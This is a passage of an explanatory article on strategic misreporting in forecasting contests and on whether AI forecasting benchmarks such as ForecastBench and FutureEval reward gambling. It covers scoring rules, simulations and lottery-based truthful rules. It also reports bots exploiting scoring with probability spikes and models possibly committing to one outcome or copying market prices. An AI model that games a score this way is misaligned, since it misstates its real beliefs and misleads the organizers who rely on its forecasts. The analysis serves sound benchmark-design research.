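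With one forecast to distort, the best choice was to move the centre of the distribution by 50 units (the typical spread was about 20) and change the spread by 12. With two forecasts, the best choice was to leave the centres alone and change only the spreads, by 10 units.

These gains are probably a little too high. Each estimate comes from 5,000 simulated contests, so chance alone could explain the difference between 16.2% and 17.3%. Sempere and Lawsen also tried many distortions and reported the best, so the winner's curse applies here too. Distorting one forecast helps much less in a longer contest, but a forecaster can then distort more than one.

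Sempere and Lawsen also simulated a contest with ten yes-or-no questions and 35 entrants of four kinds:

- Ten skilled forecasters reported honestly. Their errors were small, so an event with a true probability of 50% might get anything from 41% to 59%.
- Ten equally skilled forecasters exaggerated every answer slightly, for example from 70% to 74%.
- Five equally skilled forecasters picked the question closest to 50% and changed their answer to 0% or 100% at random.
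- Ten unskilled forecasters had much larger errors, so a true 50% might get anything from 20% to 80%.

Forecasters who gambled on one question reached the top five most often, followed by unskilled forecasters, then those who exaggerated every forecast. Skilled forecasters who reported honestly did so least often. The gamblers had no idea how their chosen question would turn out. Under the Brier score, they gained about 0.25 on it if they guessed right and lost about 0.75 if they guessed wrong, which was worthwhile for someone who only wanted to place near the top.

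A larger simulation had 100 entrants and 30 questions with numerical answers. One entrant, who knew and reported the true distributions, had about a 10% chance of reaching the top five. Ten skilled forecasters, who halved the spread of their forecasts on five questions, had about a 15% chance each. Twenty unskilled forecasters, whose forecasts had the right spread but were often well off centre, also had about a 15% chance each. The unskilled forecasters had no strategy, like the lucky winners in Aldous's simulation.

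Whether a strategy helps also depends on what rivals do. Den Rooijen (2026), in *Competing in a prediction tournament*, simulated five ways of distorting forecasts. When all rivals were honest, accurate contestants won more often by distorting. When half the rivals distorted their forecasts, the most accurate contestants did best with a partly random distortion. When all rivals distorted theirs, distorting seemed only to lower a contestant's chance of winning. The least accurate contestants did best without distorting in every case, perhaps because their errors already made their forecasts different enough from their rivals'.

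Honest forecasters had an advantage when all the rivals distorted their forecasts because den Rooijen's rivals followed fixed formulas, which left gaps that an accurate forecaster could fill. This doesn't contradict the equilibrium in which honest forecasters never win, since in that equilibrium some rival is always exactly right.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten considered a contest to predict coin flips in which everyone plays to win, and suggested calling roughly log₂ P of the flips with certainty, where P is the number of players. For 3,000 players, that means 11 or 12 flips. Twelve flips can land in 4,096 ways, so there is roughly one player for each combination. If everyone else honestly answered 50%, calling a single flip would be enough to win half the time.

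### How common gambling is

We can't judge how well gambling works from winners' own accounts, because people who gamble and lose seldom explain their methods in public. In Alexander's contest, at least two of the top eight had distorted their forecasts, but we don't know how many of the 508 entrants did so. If 25 did, two in the top eight would be far more than chance would predict, which would suggest that the strategy helped a great deal. If 125 did, two would be about what we would expect if the strategy made no difference.

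Arfa's remark about the top and bottom teams is more useful because it includes the losers, but it is one entrant's impression. The M6 data cover every team but show only what the teams held, not why they held it.

Contestants sometimes distort their forecasts for reasons other than rank. Sempere and Lawsen quote a forecaster in the top 1% on CSET-Foretell, another forecasting site, about a question on whether the US government would bring an antitrust case against Apple, Amazon or Facebook by January 2025. The forecaster reasoned that a Yes could earn a lot of points soon, while a No would take years to resolve, and by then they probably wouldn't care about the score.

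### Whether gaming harms the combined forecast

Organizers often care less about individual forecasts than about their average, which gaming can sometimes improve. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 result by Lichtendahl and colleagues, who modeled forecasters with some shared and some private information. In that model, a simple average of the forecasts is better when forecasters game the contest than when everyone is honest.

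Suppose two forecasters start from even odds on an event, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that moves them to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Someone with both pieces would multiply the odds to get 49 to 9, or 84%. The honest forecasts average only 70%, because each forecaster has seen half of the evidence. If both exaggerate to 85%, the average is almost exactly right.

The benefit depends on how much the two forecasters exaggerate. If both go to 100%, as they might when only first place counts, the average is about 16 points too high, which is slightly worse than the 14 points too low it would be if both were honest. The benefit also depends on the forecasters having separate evidence. If both had read the same article, 70% would be the right answer and any exaggeration would make the average less accurate.

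Witkowski and colleagues don't dispute the result, but reply that organizers need not use a simple average. Better methods, some of which extremize the average, consistently outperform it in practice and can take advantage of honest reports. In the example, an organizer who knew that both forecasts were honest and based on separate evidence could calculate the 84% directly, but one who received two forecasts of 85% would not know whether to make them more extreme, make them less extreme or leave them alone.

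The reply is convincing in principle, but the gain from a better method of combining forecasts can be small. In Alexander's contest, the simple average of all 508 entries beat 84% of the entrants, and a more sophisticated method beat 85%. Choosing better forecasters made more difference, since the combined forecast of 12 superforecasters beat 97%. Astral Codex Ten doesn't compare these results with what honest entries would have produced, but one gambler has little effect in a field of that size. If Kupyn exaggerated an answer by 30 points, he moved the average by only 0.06 points.

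Betting on a shared event is a different kind of gaming, because a forecaster who picks a side by coin toss is not exaggerating real evidence. In the student loan example, the honest forecast was 60%, and those who bet on the election reported 80% or 40%. If ten forecasters choose sides independently, their average will typically miss 60% by about 6 points, which adds 0.004 to its expected Brier score. With 100 forecasters, the typical miss is 2 points. But if they all choose the same side, the average is off by 20 points regardless of how many there are, which adds 0.04 to the expected score.

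Competition can also lead forecasters to share less information with each other. A top-ten Metaculus forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen that they had written fewer comments over time, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, after realizing that it was better for them not to share. The organizer still receives that person's probability, but the other entrants can't use the unshared information to improve theirs.

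## How AI forecasting benchmarks rank models and whether models gamble

ForecastBench bases its scores on the Brier score, and FutureEval, Metaculus' benchmark for AI forecasters, bases its scores on the logarithmic score. Both rules are strictly proper. But both benchmarks publish rankings, and the questions in each set come largely from the same few months of news. A forecaster that commits to one outcome could therefore finish first, depending on how the organizers add up the scores and how close the leaders are.

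### How ForecastBench ranks its entrants

Each fortnightly round of ForecastBench now has 250 "market" questions from prediction platforms and 250 "dataset" questions generated from databases, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger. The two halves count equally. The baseline leaderboard tests unmodified models, without tools or market prices. On the tournament leaderboard, teams can add any tools, and the prompt includes a recent market price. New models appear on the leaderboard only after 50 days, because earlier results are too unreliable.

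Models that join at different times answer different questions, so the organizers adjust the Brier score for difficulty. The difficulty of a market question is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due, and a forecaster's adjusted score is their squared error minus the market's. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, recomputed the tournament scores from the published code and data. The superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.0830 on their 57 resolved market questions, against 0.1003 for the market. Their adjusted score is therefore −0.0173, and a negative score means they beat the market. For dataset questions, a statistical model estimates the difficulty from all the entrants' results.

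Subtracting the market's error doesn't change a forecaster's incentives, because the forecast doesn't affect that error. The last step can change them, because it takes a square root to convert the result into the Brier Index. Kučinskas and colleagues originally wrote that the index was strictly proper, but a reader objected that on a single question it amounts to absolute error. The Forecasting Research Institute conceded the mistake and explained that it doesn't affect the ranking, because on a given set of questions a lower average Brier score always means a higher index.

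Committing to one outcome can still give a higher expected index if one event decides enough of the answers. Suppose an event with a 70% chance settles every question. An honest forecaster reports 70% throughout and gets an index of 70% if the event happens and 30% if it doesn't, for an average of 58%. A forecaster who reports 100% gets an index of 100% or 0%, for an average of 70%, even though their expected Brier score is worse (0.30 against 0.21). With hundreds of unrelated questions, the average Brier score varies so little that taking its square root makes almost no difference to which forecaster does better on average.

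ForecastBench is much closer to the second case, but some of its questions are related. Entrants forecast each dataset question for up to eight dates, and the answers for neighbouring dates will often match. A rise in the whole stock market would also make Yes more likely on many of the questions about share prices.

### How FutureEval ranks and pays bots

Metaculus gives major AI models the same simple prompt and ranks them on a leaderboard by the differences between their logarithmic scores. Developers can also enter their own bots in tournaments. The main tournament runs three times a year and offers $50,000 in prizes for 300 to 500 questions. A smaller one, MiniBench, pays $1,000 every two weeks for about 60 questions.

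In the tournaments, a bot's peer score on a question is calculated by taking the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome, subtracting the average of the other bots' logarithms, and multiplying by 100. Metaculus limits yes-or-no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so a bot that is almost certain and wrong loses several hundred points rather than an infinite number. A bot's rank depends on its total score, and its share of the prize money is proportional to the square of that total. Bots with a negative total receive no prize money.

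In *New Tournament Scoring*, Sylvain explains why the prize formula squares the total. Prizes directly proportional to the total would have given everyone a very small share, while the previous formula concentrated the money so much that in some tournaments a single forecaster took more than 90% of it. Applied to past tournaments, the square would have given the best forecaster 21% of the money on average and the top ten 73%.

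Metaculus calls the rule "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions. Squaring does reward variation, since two totals of 3,000 and 5,000 earn more between them than two totals of 4,000. But the effect is small for a bot that is doing well. Suppose the bot believes an event has probability p, all its rivals report q, and it expects a total of S from the other questions. The report that maximises its expected squared total exceeds p by about

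100 × p(1 − p) × [ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q))] / S.

If p is 80%, q is 60% and S is 4,000, the best report is 80.4%. For a bot that expects only 1,000 points, the best report is about 82%.

A good bot would lose more by betting on an event that affects many questions. Suppose 60 questions depend on a hidden coin, as in the earlier example where each answer has a 2/3 or 1/3 chance of being Yes. Compared with honestly reporting 50%, committing to the correct side gains about 340 points in total, and committing to the wrong side loses about 1,050. A bot that expected 4,000 points from honest forecasts would lower its expected prize by about 14% by committing. Only bots with an expected total near zero or below would gain, since they have little prize money to lose.

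Wanting to finish first can be a reason to gamble, even when the gamble lowers the expected prize. In the Spring 2026 tournament, according to Metaculus, the winner had 5,442 points and the runner-up 5,293. Under the squared rule, the winner's prize is only about 6% larger than the runner-up's, and tenth place still earns 47% as much as first, but only the winner can advertise a win. If the runner-up had reported 90% for one side of three questions it considered even, it would have had a 1 in 8 chance of guessing all three correctly, gaining 176 points and taking first place. The gamble would have lowered its expected prize by about 6%, and it would still have finished third if all three guesses were wrong.

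Metaculus gives less weight to questions that seem likely to resolve together. When the organizers ranked the spring bots on the bot-only questions without these weights, the top ten were the same bots, and only those in eighth and tenth place swapped. This suggests that the relationships the organizers spotted between questions had little effect on the top rankings, although they may have missed others.

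Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* also limits each user to one bot that can win prizes. This blocks the simplest way to enter two opposite forecasts and count only the better one. A company can still have several bots in the competition. Two bots with the name of Preseen, an AI forecasting company, finished second and fifth in the spring.

| Leaderboard | Score | What decides the rank | Reward | How a commitment could help |
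|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, tournament | Brier, adjusted for difficulty | Equal weight to market and dataset questions | A public rank beside superforecasters | Reward for rank, related questions |
| ForecastBench, baseline | The same, without tools or market prices | The same | A public rank among unmodified models | Related questions |
| FutureEval, model leaderboard | Logarithmic, compared between pairs of models | Skill estimated from all the pairs | A public rank among models with the same prompt | Related questions |
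| FutureEval, seasonal tournament | Logarithmic, relative to the other bots | Weighted total | A share of $50,000, by squared total | Reward for rank, related questions |
| FutureEval, MiniBench | Metaculus' usual tournament rule | Total over about 60 questions | A share of $1,000 | The same, with fewer questions to even out luck |

None of these leaderboards grades single answers or ranks by profit, but other benchmarks have done both. FutureX launched in 2025 with single-answer grading. Prophet Arena, launched the same year, reports the return on simulated bets as well as a Brier score.

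Ranking models by profit is especially poor at discouraging gambling, because a bet at a fair price loses nothing on average. Suppose a model spends $1 on each of ten unrelated events that have a 5% chance and a price of 5 cents, so that each correct bet pays $20. Its expected profit is zero, but it has a 40% chance of winning at least one bet and so making a profit of $10 or more. Under the Brier score, forecasting 100% instead of 5% for just one of those events would raise the expected penalty by 0.90.

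### How close the leaders are

Superforecasters clearly beat the best model when Karger and colleagues first ran ForecastBench (p < 0.001). In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported that superforecasters still led, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model. By July 2026, the difference was too small to detect. The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether each leading system was as accurate as the superforecasters and found one-sided p-values of 0.41 for the system from the startup Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. These results are consistent with equal accuracy but don't rule out a modest difference either way.

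On market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters. As of 11 August, Dominus calculated an adjusted score of −0.0220 for Cassi (95% confidence interval −0.0403 to −0.0055) and −0.0173 for the superforecasters (−0.0354 to −0.0016). The gap of 0.0047 is much smaller than the width of either interval. Because the superforecasters' score is an average over only 57 market questions, changing one forecast from 50% to certainty in the correct outcome would have improved it by 0.25/57, or about 0.0044, which is almost the whole gap.

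The comparison also depends on old forecasts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters answered only once, in July 2024, and worked largely alone, while the AI systems keep improving and answer new questions. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but the Forecasting Research Institute itself warns that the statistical link between the two sets of questions becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

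FutureEval avoids this problem by giving professionals and bots the same questions in the same season. The bots' score relative to the professionals was −20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in Spring 2026 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37) and −0.26 in Summer 2026. Wilson's two-sided p-value of 0.935 for the summer result implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a professional lead of about 6.5 points to a bot lead of about 6.

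A forecaster would gain 0.26 points, the professionals' average lead per question, by giving 70.2% instead of 70% to the outcome that happened. Metaculus typically asks the professionals about 100 questions a season, so their total lead was about 26 points. The bot team could have made that up on one question by reporting 65% instead of 50% for an event that happened. The team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of ten bots' forecasts, so one bot gambling could not have made up the difference, but most of the bots leaning the same way could have.

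Metaculus found that none of the top ten bots in the spring scored clearly higher than the others. Their averages ranged from 13.2 to 18.9 points per question, and the typical confidence interval was about 8.5 points wide. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot that season, but only four did in the summer.

The order of the leading models is much less certain than their general level, but none of this casts doubt on how much AI forecasters have improved. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now equal or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions, the kind used in both benchmarks.

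### Why the top entry looks better than it is

A leaderboard can reward gambling even if no developer intends it. Moderately inaccurate forecasters won Aldous's simulated tournaments when the field was crowded, and AI benchmarks have crowded fields too. The summer FutureEval had 274 bots, and Dominus counted 527 ForecastBench entries with enough resolved market questions to test. Many of these are versions of the same system. In July, entries from the developer Torchcast held the top three places on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions.

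Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a survey respondent who made the same point about AI systems beating the human score: "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance." Cassi's confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.009. If two equally good systems have independent errors of that size, the better score overstates its system's ability by 0.005 on average, slightly more than Cassi's lead over the superforecasters. With ten such systems, the best score overstates ability by 0.014 on average. The actual overstatement is probably smaller, because systems that answer the same questions tend to make similar errors.

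Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate this winner's curse for 14 AI benchmarks in *SOTA or Luck?*. They repeatedly draw a random sample of a benchmark's tasks, rank the models on it, and measure how much higher the winner scores on the sample than on the full set. After scaling for the smaller sample, they estimate that luck inflates the top score by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 173 models on 500 software tasks, the two tied leaders scored 79.2%, of which about 0.9 points was probably luck. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

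The 14 benchmarks test software engineering, customer service, instruction following and the quality of written answers, not forecasting. The overstatement could well be larger in forecasting, because the method treats tasks as independent and the effect of luck shrinks only with the square root of the number of independent tasks. If 500 forecasting questions came in blocks of ten with the same answer, they would count as only 50 independent questions. The overstatement would then be about 3.2 times as large, so an estimate of 0.9 points would become 2.8. Xu and colleagues found that their SWE-bench adjustments held up fairly well when they allowed for related tasks, but software tasks have no equivalent of an election, which can change the answers to dozens of forecasting questions at once.

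Dominus tried to account for selection by testing which entries beat the market price they had been shown. After correcting for 527 simultaneous tests, none did, and 442 were significantly worse. Without the correction, Cassi and the superforecasters both beat it. Dominus argues that these two should be tested without the correction because other people had already singled them out in July. This is convincing for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human reference from the start, but less so for Cassi. The July announcement named Cassi because it topped the same leaderboard, and many of the same results presumably went into both analyses.

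FutureEval has a better safeguard in its comparison of bots with professionals. Metaculus picks the ten bots for the team by their results on questions that the professionals don't answer, then compares the two teams on other questions. Luck in qualifying doesn't help a bot in the comparison if the questions are unrelated. But the organizers draw the professionals' questions at random from each week's list, so both sets cover the same events, and a bot that guessed right about a major event could benefit in both qualifying and the comparison.

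### Copying the market

Committing to one outcome moves a forecaster away from the consensus, but some models have stayed close to it. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5, which led ForecastBench's market questions in October 2025, mostly repeated the market prices in its prompt. Its forecasts correlated with those prices at 0.994. It gave the exact market price on 26 of 122 questions, and half of its forecasts were within about 0.5 percentage points of the market price.

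Models forecast much better when they are given the market price. ForecastBench runs its own baseline models on the same questions with and without the price. Dominus found that their median Brier Index was 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, which is hardly better than answering 50% every time. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so these models made the forecast worse by adjusting it. About three-quarters of leaderboard entries did no better than they would have by copying the price.

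A forecaster who copies the market price is therefore likely to finish above most entrants but unlikely to finish first. Their adjusted score is close to zero whatever happens, so they lose to anyone who beats the market through skill or luck. Someone who wants to win has to disagree with the price on some questions. On about half of the market questions, disagreeing gains little because the price is already within five points of 0% or 100%. Moving from 3% to 0%, for example, improves the Brier score by at most 0.0009, so a gambler would have to concentrate on the other half.

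Several recent entries also stay close to the market. Among ForecastBench's top 30, one anonymous system was within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of its forecasts, and another on 58%. Dominus cautions that this doesn't prove the systems copied the market, since a good independent forecaster would often agree with a good market. The superforecasters also saw market prices, and one wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right.

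Good Judgment gives an example of the value of disagreeing. Before the US central bank's meeting in September 2025, its superforecasters put the chance of an interest-rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and an AI system tested by the Financial Times had dropped below 90%. The bank cut rates. Good Judgment attributes the difference to judgement, which may be right, but a forecaster who rounded the market price up to 100% would have got the same score as the superforecasters. If the true chance of a cut was 92%, rounding up would beat the market's forecast about 92% of the time.

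### Whether AI forecasters commit to one outcome

Paleka and colleagues thought that the models of 2025 might be too inconsistent to benefit from leaning towards one result. In the student loan example, suppose a model answers each election question as if one party had won, but picks the party afresh each time. Its expected Brier score on those questions is then worse than an honest forecaster's whoever wins, at 0.24 compared with 0.20 after a Republican win and 0.32 compared with 0.28 after a Democratic win. To gain from the bet, the model has to pick the same party every time.

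Researchers could easily test directly whether a model gambles by giving it a set of questions that depend on one event, once with ordinary instructions and once with the added statement that only first place counts, and comparing the answers. They could also ask for the probability of the event, and of each answer under each outcome of the event, to see whether the model had averaged across the outcomes or committed to one. Nobody seems to have published such a test, so there is no good estimate of how often AI forecasters commit to one outcome, on purpose or by accident.

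Developers' descriptions of their bots suggest that deliberate gambling is uncommon among the winners. Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that most winning bots combine several forecasts, recalibrate the result, and cap their probabilities at a minimum and a maximum. Combining and capping tend to make forecasts less extreme, while recalibration can make them more or less extreme. But these bots could still bet on a shared event, because such a bet can consist entirely of moderate forecasts such as 67%. The evidence is also self-reported, from a survey that developers had to complete to receive a prize.

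Combining several runs doesn't always remove a commitment either. Suppose a model assumes a Republican win in about half its runs and reports 80% on the loan question, then assumes a Democratic win in the others and reports 40%. The average of many runs would be close to the honest forecast of 60%. The median of five runs would be either 80% or 40%, as if the model had run only once. One of the best open-source bots in the spring tournament used the median by default, and many human crowd forecasts also use it.

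In the standard prompt for its own bots, Metaculus asks the model to imagine that it is a professional forecaster at a job interview, and doesn't mention a contest. The model must describe one scenario that leads to Yes and one that leads to No before giving a probability, which should make it harder to overlook one side. Metaculus also tells the model that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. That is usually sound advice, and 67% of the spring's yes-or-no questions resolved as No. But a model that follows it too strongly will shift its forecasts too far toward the status quo on many questions at once, which works like a bet that little will change that season.

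Some developers exploit the scoring. Metaculus found that when a question asked for a whole number on a continuous scale, certain bots put all their probability on narrow spikes at the whole numbers. This raised their scores without making their forecasts better, and human entrants couldn't easily do the same with the website's controls, so the organizers changed the format of the affected questions. Developers who studied the score closely enough to find this advantage could presumably also find the advantage in a shared event. But the spikes aren't evidence that they would gamble, because the spikes raised a bot's expected score without adding risk.

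Repeated success is some evidence against luck, because a forecaster who relied on lucky guesses would rarely do well in several contests. Cassi, the leader on ForecastBench, came sixth in the spring FutureEval tournament, and Mantic's bot came fourth. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows both in the top five of the Metaculus Cup, which includes human forecasters, as of 20 August. But the contests ran during the same year and can share events or questions, so one correct guess might help in more than one of them. De Neufville also works with Preseen, a competitor of both companies.

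Models may be most likely to commit to one outcome by accident. An honest answer to the loan question requires a separate forecast for each election result. Alexander lists conditional forecasts, such as how a Democratic win would affect the chance of a stock market crash, among the abilities researchers still need to test in AI systems. A model that can't make them reliably might assume that the likelier candidate will win and base its forecast on that. If it did this on every question, its answers would match those of a gambler who had bet on the favourite.

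## Contest rules that make honest forecasts the best play

Organizers can try to remove the incentive to gamble by changing how they pick the winner. A contest rule is strictly truthful if an honest report always gives a forecaster a better chance of winning than any other report, whatever they believe and whatever their rivals do. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule, meaning one that always picks the same winner given the same forecasts and outcomes, is strictly truthful.

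The proof is a counting argument. Suppose a contest has one event and the rivals' forecasts are fixed. Any report then leads to one of four results: the forecaster wins whatever happens, wins only if the event happens, wins only if it doesn't, or never wins. There are infinitely many reports between 0% and 100%, so many of them must lead to the same result. If 70% and 71% win in exactly the same circumstances, someone who believes 70% has the same chance of winning by reporting 71%. Two events allow 16 results and more events allow many more, but the number is always finite, so the argument still holds.

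Honesty can still be one of several equally good choices under a deterministic rule. For example, if the prize always went to whoever signed up first, forecasters would have the same chance of winning whether they lied or were honest.

The counting argument does not apply when the winner is chosen by a random draw. A forecaster's chance of winning can then take any value from 0 to 1, so even the smallest change in a reported forecast can affect that chance.

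### A lottery weighted by accuracy

Witkowski and colleagues propose a lottery called ELF (short for Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism). With one event and n entrants, each entrant starts with a 1/n chance of winning. The organizers give everyone a proper score R between 0 and 1, such as 1 minus the Brier penalty, and adjust each chance by comparing the entrant's score with the average of the others:

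chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (own R − average R of the others).

They then draw the winner using these chances. The chances always add up to 1 because whatever an entrant's score adds to their own chance is subtracted in equal parts from everyone else's.

In the earlier example, one forecaster believes an event is 80% likely and the other believes it is 90% likely. Under the usual rule, the 80% forecaster has a strong reason to report more than 90%. The next table shows that forecaster's chances of winning under ELF if the rival reports 90%.

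| Report | Chance of winning if the event happens | Chance if it doesn't | Expected chance, believing 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 48.5% | 58.5% | 50.5% |
| 91% | 50.1% | 49.1% | 49.9% |
| 100% | 50.5% | 40.5% | 48.5% |

In general, reporting r instead of a belief p lowers a forecaster's expected chance of winning by (r − p)²/n, which is the expected increase in Brier score from misreporting divided by the number of entrants, n. The 90% forecaster also expects to win 50.5% of the time by being honest, because each forecaster thinks the other is wrong.

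Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores would not make honesty the best play. In the example, the two honest scores add up to 1.95 if the event happens and only 0.55 if it doesn't. The same gain in score raises a forecaster's share more when the sum is smaller, so the 80% forecaster would do best by reporting about 72%. ELF avoids this by subtracting the rivals' scores, which the forecaster can't affect.

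Subtraction also keeps honesty the best play when rivals may know more. Witkowski and colleagues give a contrasting example in which the payment is a forecaster's score multiplied by a rival's report. A forecaster who suspects that the rival already knows the answer expects the rival to report 0% if the event won't happen, which makes the payment zero. The forecaster's score then affects the payment only if the event happens, so they report 100%.

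### What the lottery costs

The best possible case for an entrant is a perfect score against rivals who all score zero. Their chance of winning is then 1/n + 1/n, or 2/n. More events don't raise this limit, because ELF averages each entrant's chances over all the events. (Equivalently, the organizers could pick one event at random and hold the lottery on that event alone.)

The summer FutureEval tournament had 274 bots. With that many entrants, each would start with a 0.36% chance of winning and could reach at most 0.73%. A bot whose average Brier score was 0.05 better than its rivals' would have a 0.38% chance, barely more than it started with.

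This drawback is unavoidable at least in the smallest contest, with two forecasters and one event. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no strictly truthful rule picks the more accurate forecaster more often than ELF does in that case. The proof covers rules that treat all entrants alike, respond smoothly to their reports and always give the more accurate forecaster the better chance.

In return, organizers get complete protection against bets on a shared event, because honest forecasts remain the best strategy under ELF even when the events are correlated. In the hidden-coin contest with 100 flips and nine rivals who report 50%, a forecaster who reports 2/3 raises their chance of winning from 10% to 48% under the usual rule. Under ELF, the same bet gives them a 10.3% chance if the coin lands their way and 9.2% if it doesn't. The average is 9.7%, which is lower than the 10% they would get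 by reporting 50%.

ELF would also let developers cheat by submitting copies of the same system, which they can make almost effortlessly in AI contests. Every entry starts with an equal chance of winning, so a developer who submitted ten versions of one bot against 273 other entries would win about 3.5% of the time, whatever the bot's quality. An organizer using ELF would need to enforce a limit of one entry per developer.

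### One lottery for each event

Witkowski and colleagues propose a second rule, I-ELF, to pick the best forecaster more reliably. It holds a separate ELF lottery for each event and gives the winner a point, and the entrant with the most points wins the contest. Better forecasters have a better chance in each lottery, so with enough independent events the best one almost certainly comes first. The points also rank all the entrants, as a leaderboard requires.

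The score must have a fixed range, which rules out the logarithmic score. A forecaster who gave 0% to something that then happened would score minus infinity, and the formula would give them a negative chance of winning. Witkowski and colleagues also prove that, under mild technical conditions, no strictly truthful rule can always favour the entrants who are more accurate by the logarithmic score. An organizer could make the logarithmic score usable by limiting forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, as Metaculus does. The worst score would then be about −6.9, and the organizer could rescale the scores to fit between 0 and 1.

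The number of events needed is a bigger problem. Imagine 100 entrants, one of whom is certain and right about every event while the other 99 are certain and wrong. The perfect forecaster has a 2% chance of winning each lottery, and each of the others has just under 1%. After 100 events, the perfect forecaster can expect to have two points, but one of the other 99 will probably have four by luck.

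I-ELF is truthful only if the forecasters think the events are independent, meaning that learning one result wouldn't change their forecasts for the others. When the results depend on a shared event, betting on that event can beat honest reporting, though not in a short contest. Suppose nine of ten entrants in the hidden-coin contest report 50%. By a normal approximation, reporting 2/3 lowers the tenth entrant's chance of winning from 10% to about 9% with 100 flips, leaves it at 10% with around 2,400 flips, and raises it to about 17% with 10,000 flips.

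In the short contest, the lotteries add so much noise that a correct bet or greater skill barely improves an entrant's chance of winning. With ten entrants and 100 independent questions, someone whose average Brier score is 0.05 better than everyone else's would win only about 13% of the time.

### Near-honesty with fewer questions

*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) shows that the number of events I-ELF needs grows roughly as n log n, where n is the number of forecasters. This improves on the n² log n in the original proof but is still far more than honest forecasters would need under the usual rule. The paper also gives a rule that needs only about log(n)/ε² events, where ε is how far the winner's accuracy may fall short of the best, but forecasters are only approximately honest under this rule.

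The rule, Multiplicative Weights, comes from machine learning. If S is an entrant's total score, with 1 minus the Brier penalty for each question, the entrant's chance of winning is proportional to

e^(ηS),

where the organizer chooses the number η. At zero, everyone has the same chance. At a very high value, the entrant with the highest total almost always wins, as under the usual rule.

A low η keeps forecasters nearly honest. One question can change S by at most 1, and over that range a low η makes the curve e^(ηS) almost a straight line, which honesty under a proper score requires. Frongillo and colleagues prove that for any η below 1/4, a forecaster always lowers their chance of winning by straying more than 4η from their belief. When η is 0.0025, that limit is one percentage point. They also show that adding random noise to every total and picking the highest can work equally well if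 the noise has a suitable distribution.

The next table uses their formulas to show how many questions are enough to guarantee, with 95% probability, that the winner's accuracy is within 0.1 of the best. Accuracy here depends on the average squared distance from the true probabilities, so a gap of 0.1 is large. It is the difference between a perfect forecaster and one who is always about 32 percentage points off.

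| Rule | 100 entrants | 1,000 entrants |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins, if everyone is honest | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| One lottery per event (I-ELF) | 440,000 | 5.6 million |
| Multiplicative Weights | 166,000 | 212,000 |

These figures are worst-case guarantees, and a real contest might need far fewer questions. Multiplicative Weights works better with a large field. But it guarantees honesty by making the winner less predictable, and the effect is severe in a contest of realistic length. With η at 0.0025, an entrant who leads a rival by 5 points after 100 questions is only 1.3% more likely to win than that rival. To be ten times as likely to win, the entrant would need a lead of about 920 points.

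An organizer with 400 questions could raise η to 0.05. An entrant who scored 0.05 better per question than a rival would then be 2.7 times as likely as that rival to win, but the guarantee would allow misreports of up to 20 percentage points. Frongillo and colleagues also warn that an approximately truthful rule may not stop forecasters from spending time on strategy.

Their proof assumes that forecasters wouldn't change their beliefs if they saw their rivals' forecasts. ELF doesn't need this assumption. It is unknown whether an exactly truthful rule could work with as few questions, but Frongillo and colleagues show that no rule of the I-ELF type, which awards one point per event, can.

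### When the events are correlated

The proof for Multiplicative Weights also assumed independent events. In 2025, Frongillo and colleagues extended it and were the first to prove that a contest rule could be both accurate and approximately truthful when events are correlated. They used the measure of dependence described earlier, in which a question may depend strongly on a group of up to b questions and only weakly on the rest.

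A group of b related questions can move an entrant's total by up to b points at once. To keep the curve nearly straight over that wider range, the organizer has to make η smaller in proportion to b, which makes the draw more random. The number of events that Frongillo and colleagues can prove to be enough is

400 b² ln(8n/δ) / ε²,

where δ is the permitted chance of picking a forecaster who isn't good enough. For 100 entrants and the same standard as in the table, this is about 390,000 questions if b is 1 and 39 million if b is 10. In the example of a benchmark with 45 questions that depend on an election, it would be about 780 million.

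Squaring the group size may overstate how many questions are needed. If the questions came in separate blocks of ten with identical answers, matching the information in a set of independent questions would take ten times as many questions, not 100 times. But the proof also requires that questions outside a group barely affect those inside it. For a permitted accuracy gap of 0.1, they may change a probability by no more than half a percentage point. A presidential election would change many probabilities by far more than that, so all the questions it affects have to count as one group.

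If one event affects the whole benchmark, as the hidden coin does, b is as large as the number of questions, and the required number of questions grows faster than the organizers can add them. The guarantee therefore covers benchmarks with many small clusters of related questions, but not those dominated by a single event, where a bet is most attractive.

### Scoring entrants against their best peers

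For organizers who dislike picking winners by lottery, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) propose a deterministic alternative in *WOMAC*, named after the "wisdom of the most accurate crowd". They attribute much of the problem to scoring forecasts against outcomes, which are a noisy guide to forecast quality. If an event with a 5% chance happens, someone who forecast 6% gets a Brier penalty of 0.88. WOMAC would instead compare that forecast with an estimate of the true probability. If the estimate were 4%, the penalty would be 0.0004.

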